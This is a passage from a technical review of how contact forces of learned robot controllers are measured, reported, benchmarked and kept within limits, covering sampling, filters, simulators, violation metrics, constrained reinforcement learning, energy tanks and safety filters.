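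They also drove an arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 m/s and recorded the contact with a fast external force sensor. The contact lasted about 10 ms. The torque estimate began to rise clearly only about 5 ms after the force did, and it stayed high after the contact ended. The estimate was useful for stopping the robot, but it did not track how the force changed during the impact. The method did much better with a steady load. When the team attached a 2.4 kg mass that the controller did not account for, the estimated force matched the mass's weight of about 23.5 N even as the arm moved.

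### How a slow log loses the peak

Even a perfect sensor is of little use if the robot rarely saves its reading. In the mass-and-spring model, the example arm hits a pinned hand with a pulse shaped like half a sine wave. With a mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, its duration is

T = π√(m/k) ≈ 23 ms

A log with 30 entries a second leaves 33.3 ms between samples. If the impact is equally likely to begin at any moment in that interval, there is a probability of 1 − 22.9/33.3, or about 31%, that no sample falls within the 22.9 ms pulse and the log contains no record of the contact.

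The log records at least 90% of the peak force in only about one run in five. In more than half of all runs, it records less than half the peak or nothing. If the motors keep pushing with 50 N after the impact, the log may show little more than that 50 N, even though the impact peaked at 196 N.

| Samples per second | Lowest peak the log can show | Average recorded peak |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 N | 60 N |
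| 60 | 57 N | 109 N |
| 100 | 106 N | 126 N |
| 1,000 | 137 N | 137 N |

Hard contacts need faster sampling. Against the metal fixture from the earlier example, with a stiffness of 1,000 N/mm, the pulse lasts about 6 ms. Logging at 30 Hz would miss the pulse in 81% of runs, and logging at 100 Hz would miss it in 37%.

The fast control loop can track the highest force since the last log entry and save it along with the current force. The log then keeps the peak while staying at 30 entries a second. This works better than repeating the test, which makes it more likely that some run catches part of an impact but leaves the average recorded peak too low.

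### What a filter does to the peak

The table shows how a first-order low-pass filter changes the 137 N pulse. The momentum observer behaves like such a filter, with a cut-off frequency of K/(2π), so the same calculation applies to it.

| Filter or observer | Cut-off | Recorded peak |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | 100 Hz | 134 N |
| Low-pass filter | 50 Hz | 126 N |
| Observer, gain 75 per second | 12 Hz | 80 N |
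| Observer, gain 25 per second | 4 Hz | 39 N |
| Observer, gain 10 per second | 1.6 Hz | 18 N |

The lowest gain comes from Chen and colleagues, who used it for wiping, where the force changes slowly and a lag of 100 ms may be acceptable. At that gain, a blow close to the 140 N limit for a clamped hand would register as a light touch. These figures assume a perfect model of the arm, so friction would add more error.

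Filtering before logging also spreads the pulse over a longer time, so a 30 Hz log is less likely to miss the contact completely. The largest force the log can record is still the filtered peak. Filtering the log afterwards cannot recover an impact that fell between samples.

Nguyen and colleagues removed every spike that lasted only one or two samples before taking the peak. Such spikes are often electrical noise, but the effect of removing them depends on the sampling rate, which they do not report. At 1,000 samples a second, the rule would remove only events shorter than about 3 ms, but at 50 samples a second it would always delete the example arm's 23 ms impact.

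With a clearance of 0.02 mm around the peg, the average estimated force was 6 to 8 N, below the 10 N threshold that the insertion controller received as an input. The peaks were still 33 to 40 N after the spikes had gone. A conventional controller produced peaks of up to 74 N. Because both sets of data were processed in the same way, the comparison between controllers is more trustworthy than either absolute peak.

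### Contact forces in a simulator

A simulator has no sensor noise and can report the force on any surface, but that force comes from a rule its developers chose. Some simulators let objects overlap slightly and push them apart as a spring and damper would:

f = kδ + bδ̇

Here δ is the depth of the overlap, k the stiffness and b the damping. Nguyen and colleagues trained their network against a virtual surface of this kind, simulated at 150 steps a second.

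The simulated peak force depends on the step length because the simulator calculates the force only at each step. One simple scheme updates the speed and then the position, with no damping. At 150 steps a second, it gives a peak of about 129 to 146 N when the example arm hits the 75 N/mm spring, depending on where in a step contact begins. The correct value is 137 N, so the error is modest. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/mm, the same scheme gives anything from 150 to nearly 1,700 N instead of 500 N, and the arm can rebound much faster than it arrived.

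Developers can keep the simulation stable by using shorter time steps or a softer contact. Shorter steps take more computing time, and a softer contact lowers the simulated peak force. The peak grows with the square root of the stiffness, so making a surface four times softer halves it.

Other simulators treat surfaces as rigid. At each step, a solver finds the impulse that prevents the objects from passing through each other, and the reported force is that impulse divided by the step length. Stopping the example arm takes an impulse of 1 N·s. If it stops within one step, the simulator reports 150 N at 150 steps a second and 1,000 N at 1,000 steps a second. The motion is the same in both cases, so the reported peak depends more on the simulator's settings than on the contact.

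The solver usually approaches the answer through repeated corrections. If it stops too early, the objects still overlap, and the next step may push them apart with extra force. Nguyen and colleagues used many corrections, which reduces this error. During training, they also averaged the force over each 20 ms control interval. This average is a sensible training signal, but it would reduce the example arm's 137 N pulse to between 50 and 98 N.

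The team's evidence on how well simulation matches reality is indirect. Both in simulation and on the real robot, the humanoid's joints moved further from their targets when it squeezed the box harder. The team concluded that this supports the trend in the simulated forces, but not their absolute values.

The peg insertion results also differed between simulation and the real arm. At a clearance of 0.02 mm and position errors of up to 5 mm, the network succeeded in 75% of simulated trials but only 36 to 58% of real ones. At 0.1 mm, it did slightly better on the real arm, with 96 to 100% against 93% in simulation. In 97% of failed trials on the real arm, with either controller, the peg entered the hole and then jammed. In a separate simulation at 0.02 mm, 58% of the conventional controller's failures happened at the rim. The two tests classified failures differently, but such a large gap suggests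 that the simulator did not reproduce friction and side forces inside the hole well.

Simulated impact forces near people need even more caution, because a simulator with the same simple spring and masses as the ISO/TS 15066 formula would have the same large errors on real arms. An engineer can first test the calculation by simulating the example arm against the 75 N/mm spring and checking that the peak force is close to 137 N and barely changes when the time step is halved. To test whether the simulation describes the real robot, the engineer still has to repeat the contact on a PFMD and compare the two force curves.

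### What a reported peak must state

Besides the sampling rate and filter, a report of a peak force has to describe the sensor and what it measured. For the example arm, a complete record might look like this:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Six-axis strain-gauge sensor, with its model and range |
| Location | Between the wrist and the gripper |
| Axis or magnitude | Component along the direction of impact |
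| Sampling rate | 1,000 samples a second, with the highest value kept |
| Filter | First-order low-pass, 100 Hz |
| Tool compensation | Weight and inertia of the 1 kg gripper subtracted |

To interpret a contact force estimated from joint torques, readers also need the observer gain and the assumed contact point. For a simulated peak force, they need the time step, the solver settings, and the contact stiffness and damping.

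In one *ForceWAM* task, a robot drags its tool along a force scale with a target force of 10 N at right angles to the surface. A trial succeeds only if the robot completes the path and the contact force stays between 5 and 15 N. The robot succeeded in 85% of trials, whereas none of the outside methods that Xu and colleagues tested exceeded 20%. *ForceWAM* identifies the arm and the six-axis sensor at its end, but does not give the sampling rate, filter or tool compensation, or specify whether the scale or the robot's sensor determined success.

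Because the contact is continuous, a slow log would distort this result less than it would an impact measurement, but it could still miss short spikes. Uncorrected tool weight could matter more. If the wrist sensor determined success, half a kilogram could shift a 10 N reading by 4.9 N, almost to the edge of the permitted range. The choice of axis also matters because the total force, unlike the perpendicular force, includes friction along the surface.

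## Turning a force record into violation metrics

A force record from a single trial can hold thousands of readings, which researchers usually reduce to one or two numbers. Which numbers they choose can reverse the ranking of two controllers, even with the same sensor and limit.

Suppose two controllers each run for 10 s under a limit of 10 N. Controller A presses with 11 N for 1 s, and controller B presses with 20 N for 0.1 s. Both press with 8 N the rest of the time. The force exceedance at time t is

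e(t) = max(0, |f(t)| − f_limit)

where f is the measured force. The table gives six metrics for an episode of length T.

| Metric | Formula | A | B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | Yes if e(t) > 0 at any time | Yes | Yes | Size, duration, number |
| Time in violation | Steps with e > 0, divided by all steps | 10% | 1% | Size |
| Longest violation | Longest unbroken run with e > 0 | 1 s | 0.1 s | Size, repeats |
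| Peak exceedance | max e(t) | 1 N | 10 N | Duration, repeats |
| Mean exceedance | (1/T) ∫ e(t) dt | 0.1 N | 0.1 N | Whether the excess was brief and large or long and small |
| Smallest margin | min (f_limit − \|f(t)\|) | −1 N | −10 N | Duration, repeats |

A looks ten times worse than B by time in violation, but ten times better by peak exceedance. Mean exceedance is the share of time in violation multiplied by the average exceedance during that time, so it is the same for both (10% of 1 N for A and 1% of 10 N for B).

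### What the numbers depend on

Longer episodes give a controller more chances to break the limit. If violations occur at random, once every 100 s on average, about 10% of 10-second episodes and 45% of 60-second episodes contain at least one. Any-violation rates are therefore comparable only between episodes of similar length.

Idle time lowers both time in violation and mean exceedance. If the log starts 10 s before the robot touches anything, A's time in violation drops from 10% to 5% and its mean exceedance from 0.1 N to 0.05 N, although the contact is identical. Dividing by the time in contact avoids this.

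Peak exceedance and smallest margin each come from a single reading, so noise and slow logging affect them most. During a violation, they give the same information with opposite signs. When no violation occurs, peak exceedance is zero for every controller, but the margin is still much smaller for a controller that peaks at 9.9 N than for one that peaks at 4 N.

Other metrics need many episodes. An upper quantile of episode peaks, in newtons, is the force that a chosen share of episodes stayed at or below. Suppose a robot peaks at 8 N in 995 episodes and at 50 N in the other five. The 99th percentile is 8 N, so a reader who sees only that figure won't learn of the 50 N contacts. Reporting the maximum as well would reveal them, but the maximum tends to rise with the number of episodes, so it is only comparable between tests with the same number of episodes.

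Violations per operating hour is the number of separate violations divided by the hours of operation. If A and B repeat their 10-second episodes without a break, each has 360 violations an hour. Counting violations requires a rule for when one ends and another begins, because a force fluctuating around the 10 N limit could cross it dozens of times a second. An engineer might count a new violation only after the force has stayed below the limit for half a second. The rate doesn't measure how severe each violation was.

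### Matching the metric to the harm

Breakage depends mainly on peak force. A brittle part that cracks at 15 N survives controller A but breaks under controller B, so mean exceedance is useless here and time in violation ranks the two controllers in the wrong order. For a batch of parts, the upper quantiles and maximum of the peak forces are the useful figures.

Metal fatigue depends on the number and size of load cycles. The damage per cycle rises steeply with load. If it rises with the fifth power of load, which is plausible for a metal part, one cycle to 20 N does as much damage as about 20 cycles to 11 N. An engineer therefore needs a count of load cycles sorted by size. The count should include cycles below the limit, because they can also add damage even though their exceedance is zero.

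Assessing pain requires at least two numbers for force, the transient and quasi-static peaks that a tester reads from a force curve, and the same two peaks for pressure. An average over the episode would hide a painful blow. For example, a 300 N impact lasting 20 ms exceeds the hand's transient limit of 280 N but adds less than 0.01 N to the mean exceedance over a minute.

### Counting success and safety together

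A robot can avoid exceeding a force limit by not moving, so safety metrics should be reported with a measure of task performance. Constraint-compliant success is the share of trials that complete the task without any violation. It excludes tasks completed by exceeding a force limit, but it does not show why the other trials failed.

The force-scale task in *ForceWAM*, which permits forces of 5 to 15 N, shows why the reason for a failure matters. Xu and colleagues compared their method with others, two of which had success rates of 15% and 20%. In the trials that the paper illustrates, these two lost contact partway through, so their low scores are not evidence that they pressed too hard. Separate counts for forces below 5 N and above 15 N would show whether they did.

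*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for vision-language-action models, sorts every trial into four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. The strongest of the four models with complete results, OpenVLA-oft, succeeded in 48% of trials, and one in eight of those successes was unsafe. The weakest, ACT, succeeded in 32% of trials, and three in eight of its successes were unsafe. ACT's failures were also more often unsafe. 54% of them involved a violation, compared with 29% for OpenVLA-oft, so greater caution does not explain ACT's lower success rate in this test.

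Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting episodes that succeed, episodes that violate a limit, and episodes that succeed safely as separate figures rather than one score. They also call for reporting how severe the violations are and how much results vary between training runs, since the best run alone can hide unsafe behaviour.

### Cost budgets

Reinforcement learning has its own convention for measuring safety, the constrained Markov decision process. At each step t, the controller receives a reward r_t for progress on the task and a cost c_t for unsafe behaviour. Training looks for the controller with the highest expected total reward whose expected total cost stays within a budget d:

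maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

The discount factor γ, at most 1, gives later steps less weight. Each type of hazard can have its own cost and budget. Lyu and colleagues credit Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium with popularising the reporting of accumulated cost alongside task performance. According to Zhang and colleagues, such suites still lack a standard way to evaluate contact force.

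The unit of the total depends on how the designer defines the cost. Suppose controllers A and B run at 100 steps a second, and each step above 10 N costs 1. A's total is 100 and B's is 10. With a budget of 25, B is acceptable and A is not, although B exceeded the limit by ten times as much. If the cost is instead the exceedance in newtons, both totals are 100. If it is the square of the exceedance, A's total is still 100 but B's is 1,000.

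A cost that depends on force still has this problem, because the budget applies to an average over many episodes. Suppose a controller stays below 10 N in 99 out of 100 episodes, but in the other one it hits something with 500 N for 50 ms. Each of the five steps in that impact adds 490 to the cost, for a total of 2,450. That averages 24.5 per episode, so the controller meets the budget of 25 despite the 500 N impact. Discounting can make the total even less informative. With γ = 0.99, a violation halfway through a 1,000-step episode counts less than 1% as much as the same violation at the start.

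According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA, a 2025 training method for vision-language-action models, uses this framework. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training has no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot runs. *ShieldVLA* (2026) proposes an alternative and reports a 57% lower cumulative safety cost on average than SafeVLA. That reduction could come from fewer, shorter or milder violations, and the total doesn't distinguish them. The training signal for *ShieldVLA* comes from safety scores that a vision-language model assigns, not from force measurements.

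A cost can accumulate without a violation. Lyu and colleagues add cost once the margin falls below a warning threshold, before the robot reaches the limit. They also count the steps spent in the warning or violation zone, which they call risk exposure time. In one pot-lifting episode, the robot spent about 40% of the time too near a heat source without crossing the hard limit. The cost is useful as an early warning, but a positive value does not prove that the robot broke a limit.

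### Signed margins for rules with time in them

Some limits depend on how long a force lasts. An engineer might allow short spikes but require the force to drop back to 10 N within 0.2 s. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. Its robustness value is a margin that is positive if the robot kept the rule and negative if it broke it.

The calculation starts with the margin at each moment, here 10 − |f(t)|. For a condition that must always hold, the robustness is the smallest margin over time. For a condition that must hold at some point within a window, it is the largest margin in that window. When several conditions must all hold, it is the smallest of their values. The rule about spikes therefore has the robustness

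ρ = min over t of [ max of (10 − |f(t′)|) for t′ from t to t + 0.2 s ]

Controller A stays at 11 N for a full second, so some windows contain only 11 N, and A breaks this rule with a robustness of −1 N. Every window in B's record includes a moment at 8 N, so B satisfies the rule with a robustness of +2 N. If the engineer adds a cap of 15 N at all times, A's margin is 4 N and B's is −5 N. The robustness of the combined rule is then −1 N for A and −5 N for B.

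The limits for a clamped hand fit the same pattern. The force must always stay below 280 N, and from half a second after first touch it must stay below 140 N. In the earlier test-rig example, the arm peaked at 196 N and settled at 50 N, so the margins are 84 N and 90 N, and the robustness is the smaller of the two, 84 N.

Robustness has the same weakness as the smallest margin, since it comes from the worst moment of the worst condition. It is also hard to interpret when a rule combines quantities with different units, because the smaller of a 3 N margin and a 2 mm margin has no physical meaning.

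Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, a way of scoring existing simulated tasks for safety, handle this by dividing each violation by a fixed scale:

d = min(1, max(0, −ρ)/Δ)

For contact force, the limit and Δ are both 200 N, so a contact of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5, and one of 400 N or more scores 1. For movement of a bystander object, both are 5 mm, so pushing it 7.5 mm also scores 0.5. Fan and colleagues caution that equal scores do not mean equal harm. Their Violation Severity Index is the average of the worst score in each episode, with safe episodes counted as zero.

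### When less force means worse work

*Force-Modulated Dexterity* (Yuan, Held and colleagues at Amazon FAR and Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) reports mean exceedance measured on a real robot. The robot was an arm with a many-jointed hand, a force-torque sensor at the wrist and touch sensors in the fingertips. A human operator controlled the hand remotely with a motion-tracking glove but could not feel what it touched.

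The study compared three ways of carrying out the operator's commands. Stiff control followed them directly. Naive compliance gave way to force in every direction. The team's controller gave way only in selected directions, so a fingertip could, for example, back away from the table while the rest of the hand kept moving.

| Task and metric | Stiff | Naive compliance | Selective compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
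| Card picking: success | 90.9% | 37.5% | 93.8% |
| Card picking: time above threshold | 13.0% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Card picking: mean exceedance | 0.32 N | 0.10 N | 0.05 N |
| Nut and bolt: turns per episode | 23.7 | 17.0 | 20.3 |
| Nut and bolt: time above threshold | 27.4% | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Nut and bolt: mean exceedance | 0.64 N | 0.09 N | 0.57 N |

In card picking, naive compliance cut the mean exceedance by more than two thirds, but the robot failed to pick up most of the cards. On force metrics alone, this would look like a clear improvement over stiff control. Selective compliance did best on both force and success. On the nut and bolt, no controller did best on both. The stiff controller turned the nut furthest but with the most excess force, while naive compliance turned it least and with the least excess force.

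Dividing mean exceedance by the share of time above the threshold gives the average depth of a violation. In card picking, this depth was about 2.5 N for stiff control and 0.8 N for selective compliance. In the nut-and-bolt task, it was between 2.3 and 2.5 N for both, so selective compliance reduced the time spent above the threshold but not the average depth.

The same check gives a questionable result for a third task, screwdriving. Stiff control spent 0.4% of the time above the threshold with a mean exceedance of 0.186 N, which implies that the force was roughly 46 N over the threshold, on average, while above it. Either the fingers produced rare but large force spikes, or one of the two figures is wrong. Reporting the peak exceedance would have shown which.

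These numbers have several limitations. The paper's threshold for card picking is 3 N, the same force at which the selective controller starts to pull the finger back. The metric therefore measures how well the controller enforces its own setting, and the 3 N does not come from a test of what damages a card. For the nut and bolt, the paper lists a controller limit of 3 N but no separate evaluation threshold. The recordings have only 30 readings a second, so they may miss the fastest spikes.

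The paper also gives a total of 50 trials without breaking it down by controller. If each success rate in card picking came from 50 trials, the rates would all be multiples of 2%, and they aren't. Each rate may come from far fewer trials.

A human operator directed the robot in all the trials behind the force figures, so those figures do not measure learned controllers. The team later trained policies on the recordings. The policy trained on selective compliance turned the nut 60.8 times per episode, compared with 24.5 for the policy trained on stiff control, but these results do not show whether the learned policies pressed less hard.

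### What recent benchmarks count as a violation

Benchmarks for robot foundation models, large models trained for many tasks, count very different events as violations. Fan and colleagues compare several. SafeVLA, a training method with its own test environment, adds up a violation cost defined for that environment. VLA-Arena writes constraints into each task and also accumulates a cost. SafeManip and ManiGuard check rules about the order and timing of events and return a true-or-false verdict. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) makes safety part of the condition for success, and its 19,700 training demonstrations are free of collisions. None of these signals is a force in newtons, and a simple collision count treats a light brush and a hard blow alike.

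Three benchmarks from 2026 do use force, but it comes from a simulator:

| Benchmark | How force enters | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| OopsieVerse | Converts contact force into damage to objects | Any object's health falls to 95 or below, out of 100 |
| ForesightSafety-VLA | Subtracts the contact force from the allowed force | The margin falls below zero |
| SafeVLA-Bench | Compares contact forces with a limit of 200 N | Any applicable limit broken, including limits on tilt, movement and joint torque |

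The 200 N limit in SafeVLA-Bench comes from the standard for human contact, although its scenes contain no people. Fan and colleagues describe the limit as a stand-in for use in simulation rather than a certification threshold. It is far too high to protect a delicate part. A robot could apply almost 40 times the 5 N cable limit mentioned earlier without a force violation.

Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulator smooths short impacts. Half of the episodes with a force violation on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, had no violation longer than a single control step. The robot typically spent less than 2% of such an episode above the limit, so time in violation would make these contacts look negligible. Peak force is more informative here, but it is the quantity the simulator reproduces least reliably.

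Which model looks best depends on the choice of metric, even with the same recordings and limits. The table shows four of the nine models that Fan and colleagues tested on simulated kitchen tasks. Subtracting unsafe successes from all successes gives the constraint-compliant success rate.

| Model | Success | Episodes without violation | Unsafe success | Compliant success | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
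| π0 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 20.1% | 0.318 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% | 22.5% | 0.195 |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 53.1% | 24.0% | 34.4% | 0.222 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 44.2% | 0.233 |

Of the nine controllers, π0 has the fewest unsafe successes, but largely because it seldom succeeds, and it has the worst severity index. RLDX-1 has the most episodes without a violation, and π0.5 has the lowest severity. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has the most compliant successes but also the most unsafe ones. A buyer who wants finished work and can discard damaged parts might choose it. None of these metrics is enough for choosing a controller to work near people, because each combines force with events such as a tilted cup or a displaced object.

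These comparisons have rarely included real hardware. Fan and colleagues ran a small pilot on a physical arm and found 4 unsafe episodes among 26 successes, but they labelled the episodes from video. They name calibrated force sensing as the next step.

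## Keeping a learned controller within its limits

Engineers can make violations rarer and can rule some out. The table lists the main methods, roughly from the weakest guarantee to the strongest.

| Method | What it limits | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | Nothing for certain, though violations become rarer | Conditions resembling those in training |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | The average cost over many episodes | Training that has settled, and a realistic simulator |
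| Compliant control | The steady push on an obstacle | A cap on the distance between hand and target |
| Energy tank | The energy and power the motors put into a contact | Correct readings of force and speed |
| Safety filter | Any quantity the filter can predict, at every step | The model of the robot and its surroundings |

Teams often combine them. A policy trained with penalties can send its commands through a filter to a compliant controller.

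### Reward penalties

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated UR3e arm to pick small objects, such as screws, from a person's palm. When the reward covered only reaching the object, 52% of runs exceeded the 50 N force limit. Adding a force penalty cut this to 13%. Doubling the penalty's weight made the arm overly cautious. The rate fell to 0.2% once the reward also favoured smooth motion and smaller steps near the hand.

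Such a result is not a guarantee, because their scoring formula also rewards hard contact. In the final version, touching the object earns 500 points, plus 2 for every newton below 50 N or minus 2 for every newton above. Ignoring the smaller terms, a 10 N contact scores 580 and a 150 N contact scores 300. Any contact below 300 N scores more than zero, so a policy that cannot find a gentle approach still gains by hitting the hand hard. After adding random variation to the actions to imitate real conditions, Mulkana and colleagues concluded that the policy alone could not guarantee safety.

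### Constrained reinforcement learning

With a plain penalty, the designer has to guess how heavily to weigh violations. Given a cost budget instead, constrained reinforcement learning finds the weight during training. The usual technique is the Lagrangian method, which combines both aims in one expression:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

J_R is the policy's expected total reward, J_C its expected cost and d the budget. The multiplier λ is the weight, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned price of violations. Training repeats four steps:

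1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Average the cost over the batch to estimate J_C.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where α sets how fast it changes.
4. Shift the policy towards actions with a high reward minus λ times their cost.

Suppose the budget allows the force to exceed its limit in 0.2% of time steps, and α is 10. If the policy exceeds the limit in 1.2% of steps, λ rises by 0.1 per batch and reaches 0.5 after five batches. If the rate then drops to 0.1%, λ falls by only 0.01 per batch and takes 50 batches to return to zero. The policy is overcautious for much of that time, and once λ is low enough, the reward from hard contacts again exceeds the penalty.

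*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compared the usual way of adjusting λ, the multiplier on safety cost, to a badly tuned integral controller, which responds to the sum of past errors. In its experiments, cost and λ oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, and policies often exceeded the cost budget during training. Making λ also respond to the current excess and how fast it changes damped the swings. Calculating the best λ exactly would not help, because for a fixed policy, according to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it jumps from zero to its maximum as the average cost crosses the budget.

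Even after training has settled, the budget limits only an average, so a few episodes can still go far above it. In a simulated driving task, *Saute RL* (2022) recorded a mean cost of 13.7 per episode for the method of Stooke and colleagues, but one episode in a hundred had a cost of about 83 or more. Mulkana and colleagues tested a related method, constrained policy optimisation, on the palm task. Of the three methods compared, it had the lowest mean force, at 6.1 N, but its standard deviation was 44 N and it broke the 50 N limit most often.

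One answer is to learn a separate multiplier for each state, so that the limit applies in each state and not only on average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the network supplying these multipliers makes the oscillation worse and can penalise safe states near hazards.

In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a constrained policy in simulation to fit a gear onto a shaft, with a contact limit of 15 N and a budget of 0.2%, then ran it on a real robot without further training. In 20 hardware tests it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 30% for a policy trained without the constraint. In successful trials, the average peak force was 28.7 N with the constraint and 53.4 N without it. A version with a damped multiplier reduced it to 21.5 N.

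Those are large improvements, but the best average peak is still well above the 15 N limit. If the peaks follow a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 4.8 N, about nine in ten successful trials exceeded it. The figures exclude failed trials, where a jammed gear might have produced higher forces. Ding and colleagues call their constraints soft and note that performance on the real robot depends heavily on the simulator.

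Policies can also exceed their budgets in simulation. In one experiment, a four-legged robot was trained to walk in five separate runs, each starting from a different random point. Even with the damped multiplier, two of the five policies clearly exceeded at least one budget at the end of training. The average over all five met every budget, but a company deploys a single policy, which could be one of those that exceed a budget.

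### Compliant control and energy tanks

Compliant control limits force in the low-level controller that carries out the policy's commands. It is usually impedance control, the same spring-and-damper rule that moves the arm in He and Deng's insertion task. When the hand rests against an obstacle and the target is still, the damping term is zero and the push is K(x_d − x), the stiffness times the distance from the hand to the target. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, software that keeps the target within 10 mm of the measured hand position limits the steady push to 10 N, whatever target the policy outputs. The software has to limit this distance. If it only limits each change of the target to 1 mm, a policy can move the target 100 mm into a wall in 100 steps and push with 100 N.

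The cap limits the motors' push but not the total force of an impact. With the push capped at 10 N, the example arm would still hit a pinned hand with a peak force of about 147 N, of which 137 N comes from the arm's motion.

Low stiffness also reduces accuracy. At 1,000 N/m, 5 N of friction can hold the hand 5 mm from its target. Many learned controllers therefore adjust the stiffness during a task, which can add energy to a contact. If the target lies 20 mm inside a surface and the policy raises the stiffness from 1,000 to 3,000 N/m, the virtual spring gains 0.4 J, more than three times the example arm's kinetic energy.

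An energy tank limits how much of this energy reaches the robot's surroundings. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) multiplies each command by a factor

γ = min(1, P_max/p, E/(p·Δt))

where p is the power the command would deliver, P_max the power limit, E the energy left in the tank and Δt the length of a step. A robot that pushes with 40 N while moving at 0.1 m/s delivers 4 W. With a limit of 2 W, γ is 0.5 and the push drops to 20 N. A tank holding 0.5 J then runs dry after a quarter of a second, and the command goes to zero. In this version nothing refills the tank, so a long task needs a large budget.

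Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, compared energy tanks with training under energy constraints on a robot that navigates a maze by touching its walls. An ordinary policy often completed the maze in training but easily broke the energy limits when deployed. Training with energy constraints made a policy use less energy but couldn't guarantee that it would stay within the limits, because the training data were incomplete. A tank provided that guarantee but could disrupt the task when used alone. They recommend using both, so that the policy seldom reaches the limit the tank enforces.

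### The reflex policy

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues at Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, published a test of a learned form of compliance. Their reflex policy sits between a task controller and the joint controllers. It takes the commanded hand pose and the last half second of joint positions, and returns new joint targets 50 times a second. It trains on virtual springs, planes and rails. If the commanded position would produce too much force, the reward favours the position closest to it that keeps the static force within the threshold. For a surface of 1,000 N/m and a threshold of 10 N, that is 10 mm below the surface. The force limit exists only in this reward, so it is no more guaranteed than a limit set by any other reward penalty.

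In the first test, a humanoid had to lift a 1 kg box between its palms while the commanded hand positions were 7.5 to 17.5 cm inside the box. The reflex policy lifted it at all five depths. A conventional controller that followed the commands directly lifted it at four and made the arms vibrate strongly at the deepest. In simulation, the reflex policy kept the palm force at or below its 2 N threshold. Friction from two palms pressing with 2 N each could not hold up the 9.8 N box, even with a friction coefficient of 1. The box had latches that rested on the hands, so the test shows that the policy limits squeezing but not that 2 N is enough to lift a box without latches.

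The second test, run entirely in simulation, moved a tool over surfaces whose height varied by up to 20 mm, with the commanded path 15 to 45 mm below the nominal surface. On rough surfaces, the learned controller kept the force below 7.4 N for 95% of the contact time, compared with 8.7 N for a hybrid controller that was given a force target and a pressing direction in advance. On flat surfaces, the figures were almost equal, at 7.5 N for the learned controller and 7.4 N for the hybrid. The conventional controllers did not match the learned controller's balance between accuracy and force, even when they were made stiffer or softer. These figures exclude the 5% of contact time with the highest forces, so they don't show whether the robot always stayed below its 10 N threshold.

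The third test was peg insertion on a real arm, with 50 trials per condition. The table breaks down the results by hole-position error, and the peak is the highest estimated force in any trial.

| Clearance and position error | Success, reflex | Success, conventional | Peak, reflex | Peak, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 mm, no error | 58% | 22% | 34 N | 54 N |
| 0.02 mm, 2 mm error | 56% | 18% | 33 N | 74 N |
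| 0.02 mm, 5 mm error | 36% | 0% | 40 N | not reported |
| 0.1 mm, no error | 100% | 96% | 21 N | 28 N |
| 0.1 mm, 5 mm error | 96% | 76% | 26 N | 36 N |
| 0.1 mm, 9 mm error | 84% | 52% | 27 N | 48 N |

The reflex policy had more successes and lower peak forces in every matched condition. Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate insertion policy for each controller, so the gain can't be attributed to the reflex alone. Even in the easiest condition, where every trial succeeded, the highest peak force was twice the 10 N threshold.

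### Safety filters

A filter checks each command from the policy and changes it if it would lead to a violation. A control barrier function is one way to decide. Suppose the hand is at a distance h from a boundary it must not cross, and the policy commands a speed u towards it. The distance then shrinks at the rate ḣ = −u. The barrier condition lets it shrink only in proportion to what remains:

ḣ ≥ −αh, and therefore u ≤ αh

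The constant α, chosen by the engineer, is separate from the learning rate above. If the hand always moves at the highest permitted speed, the distance follows h(0)·e^(−αt), which approaches zero without crossing it. The filter sends the permitted speed closest to the requested one, which is the smaller of the policy's speed and αh. With α at 2 per second and a policy that always requests 0.25 m/s, this gives:

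| Distance to boundary | Highest permitted speed | Speed sent to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.40 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 1 cm | 0.02 m/s | 0.02 m/s |

The filter starts to slow the hand at 12.5 cm. The hand then takes 1.26 s to reach 1 cm, compared with 0.46 s without slowing. A larger α saves time but requires harder braking. With α at 10 per second, the hand starts to slow only at 2.5 cm and must decelerate at 2.5 m/s², which is too much for an arm that can brake at only 2 m/s².

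The derivation also assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded. A hand moving at 0.25 m/s travels another 12.5 mm during a 50 ms lag. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore places the boundary some distance in front of the real wall and accounts for the low-level controller's tracking error in the filter.

A predictive filter uses a model to simulate the robot carrying out the next command and then braking. If the whole prediction stays within the limits, the command passes. Otherwise the robot follows the last safe plan. With steps of 20 ms and braking at 2 m/s², the example arm would travel 5 mm during the step and 15.6 mm while stopping, so the command passes if the wall is more than 20.6 mm away.

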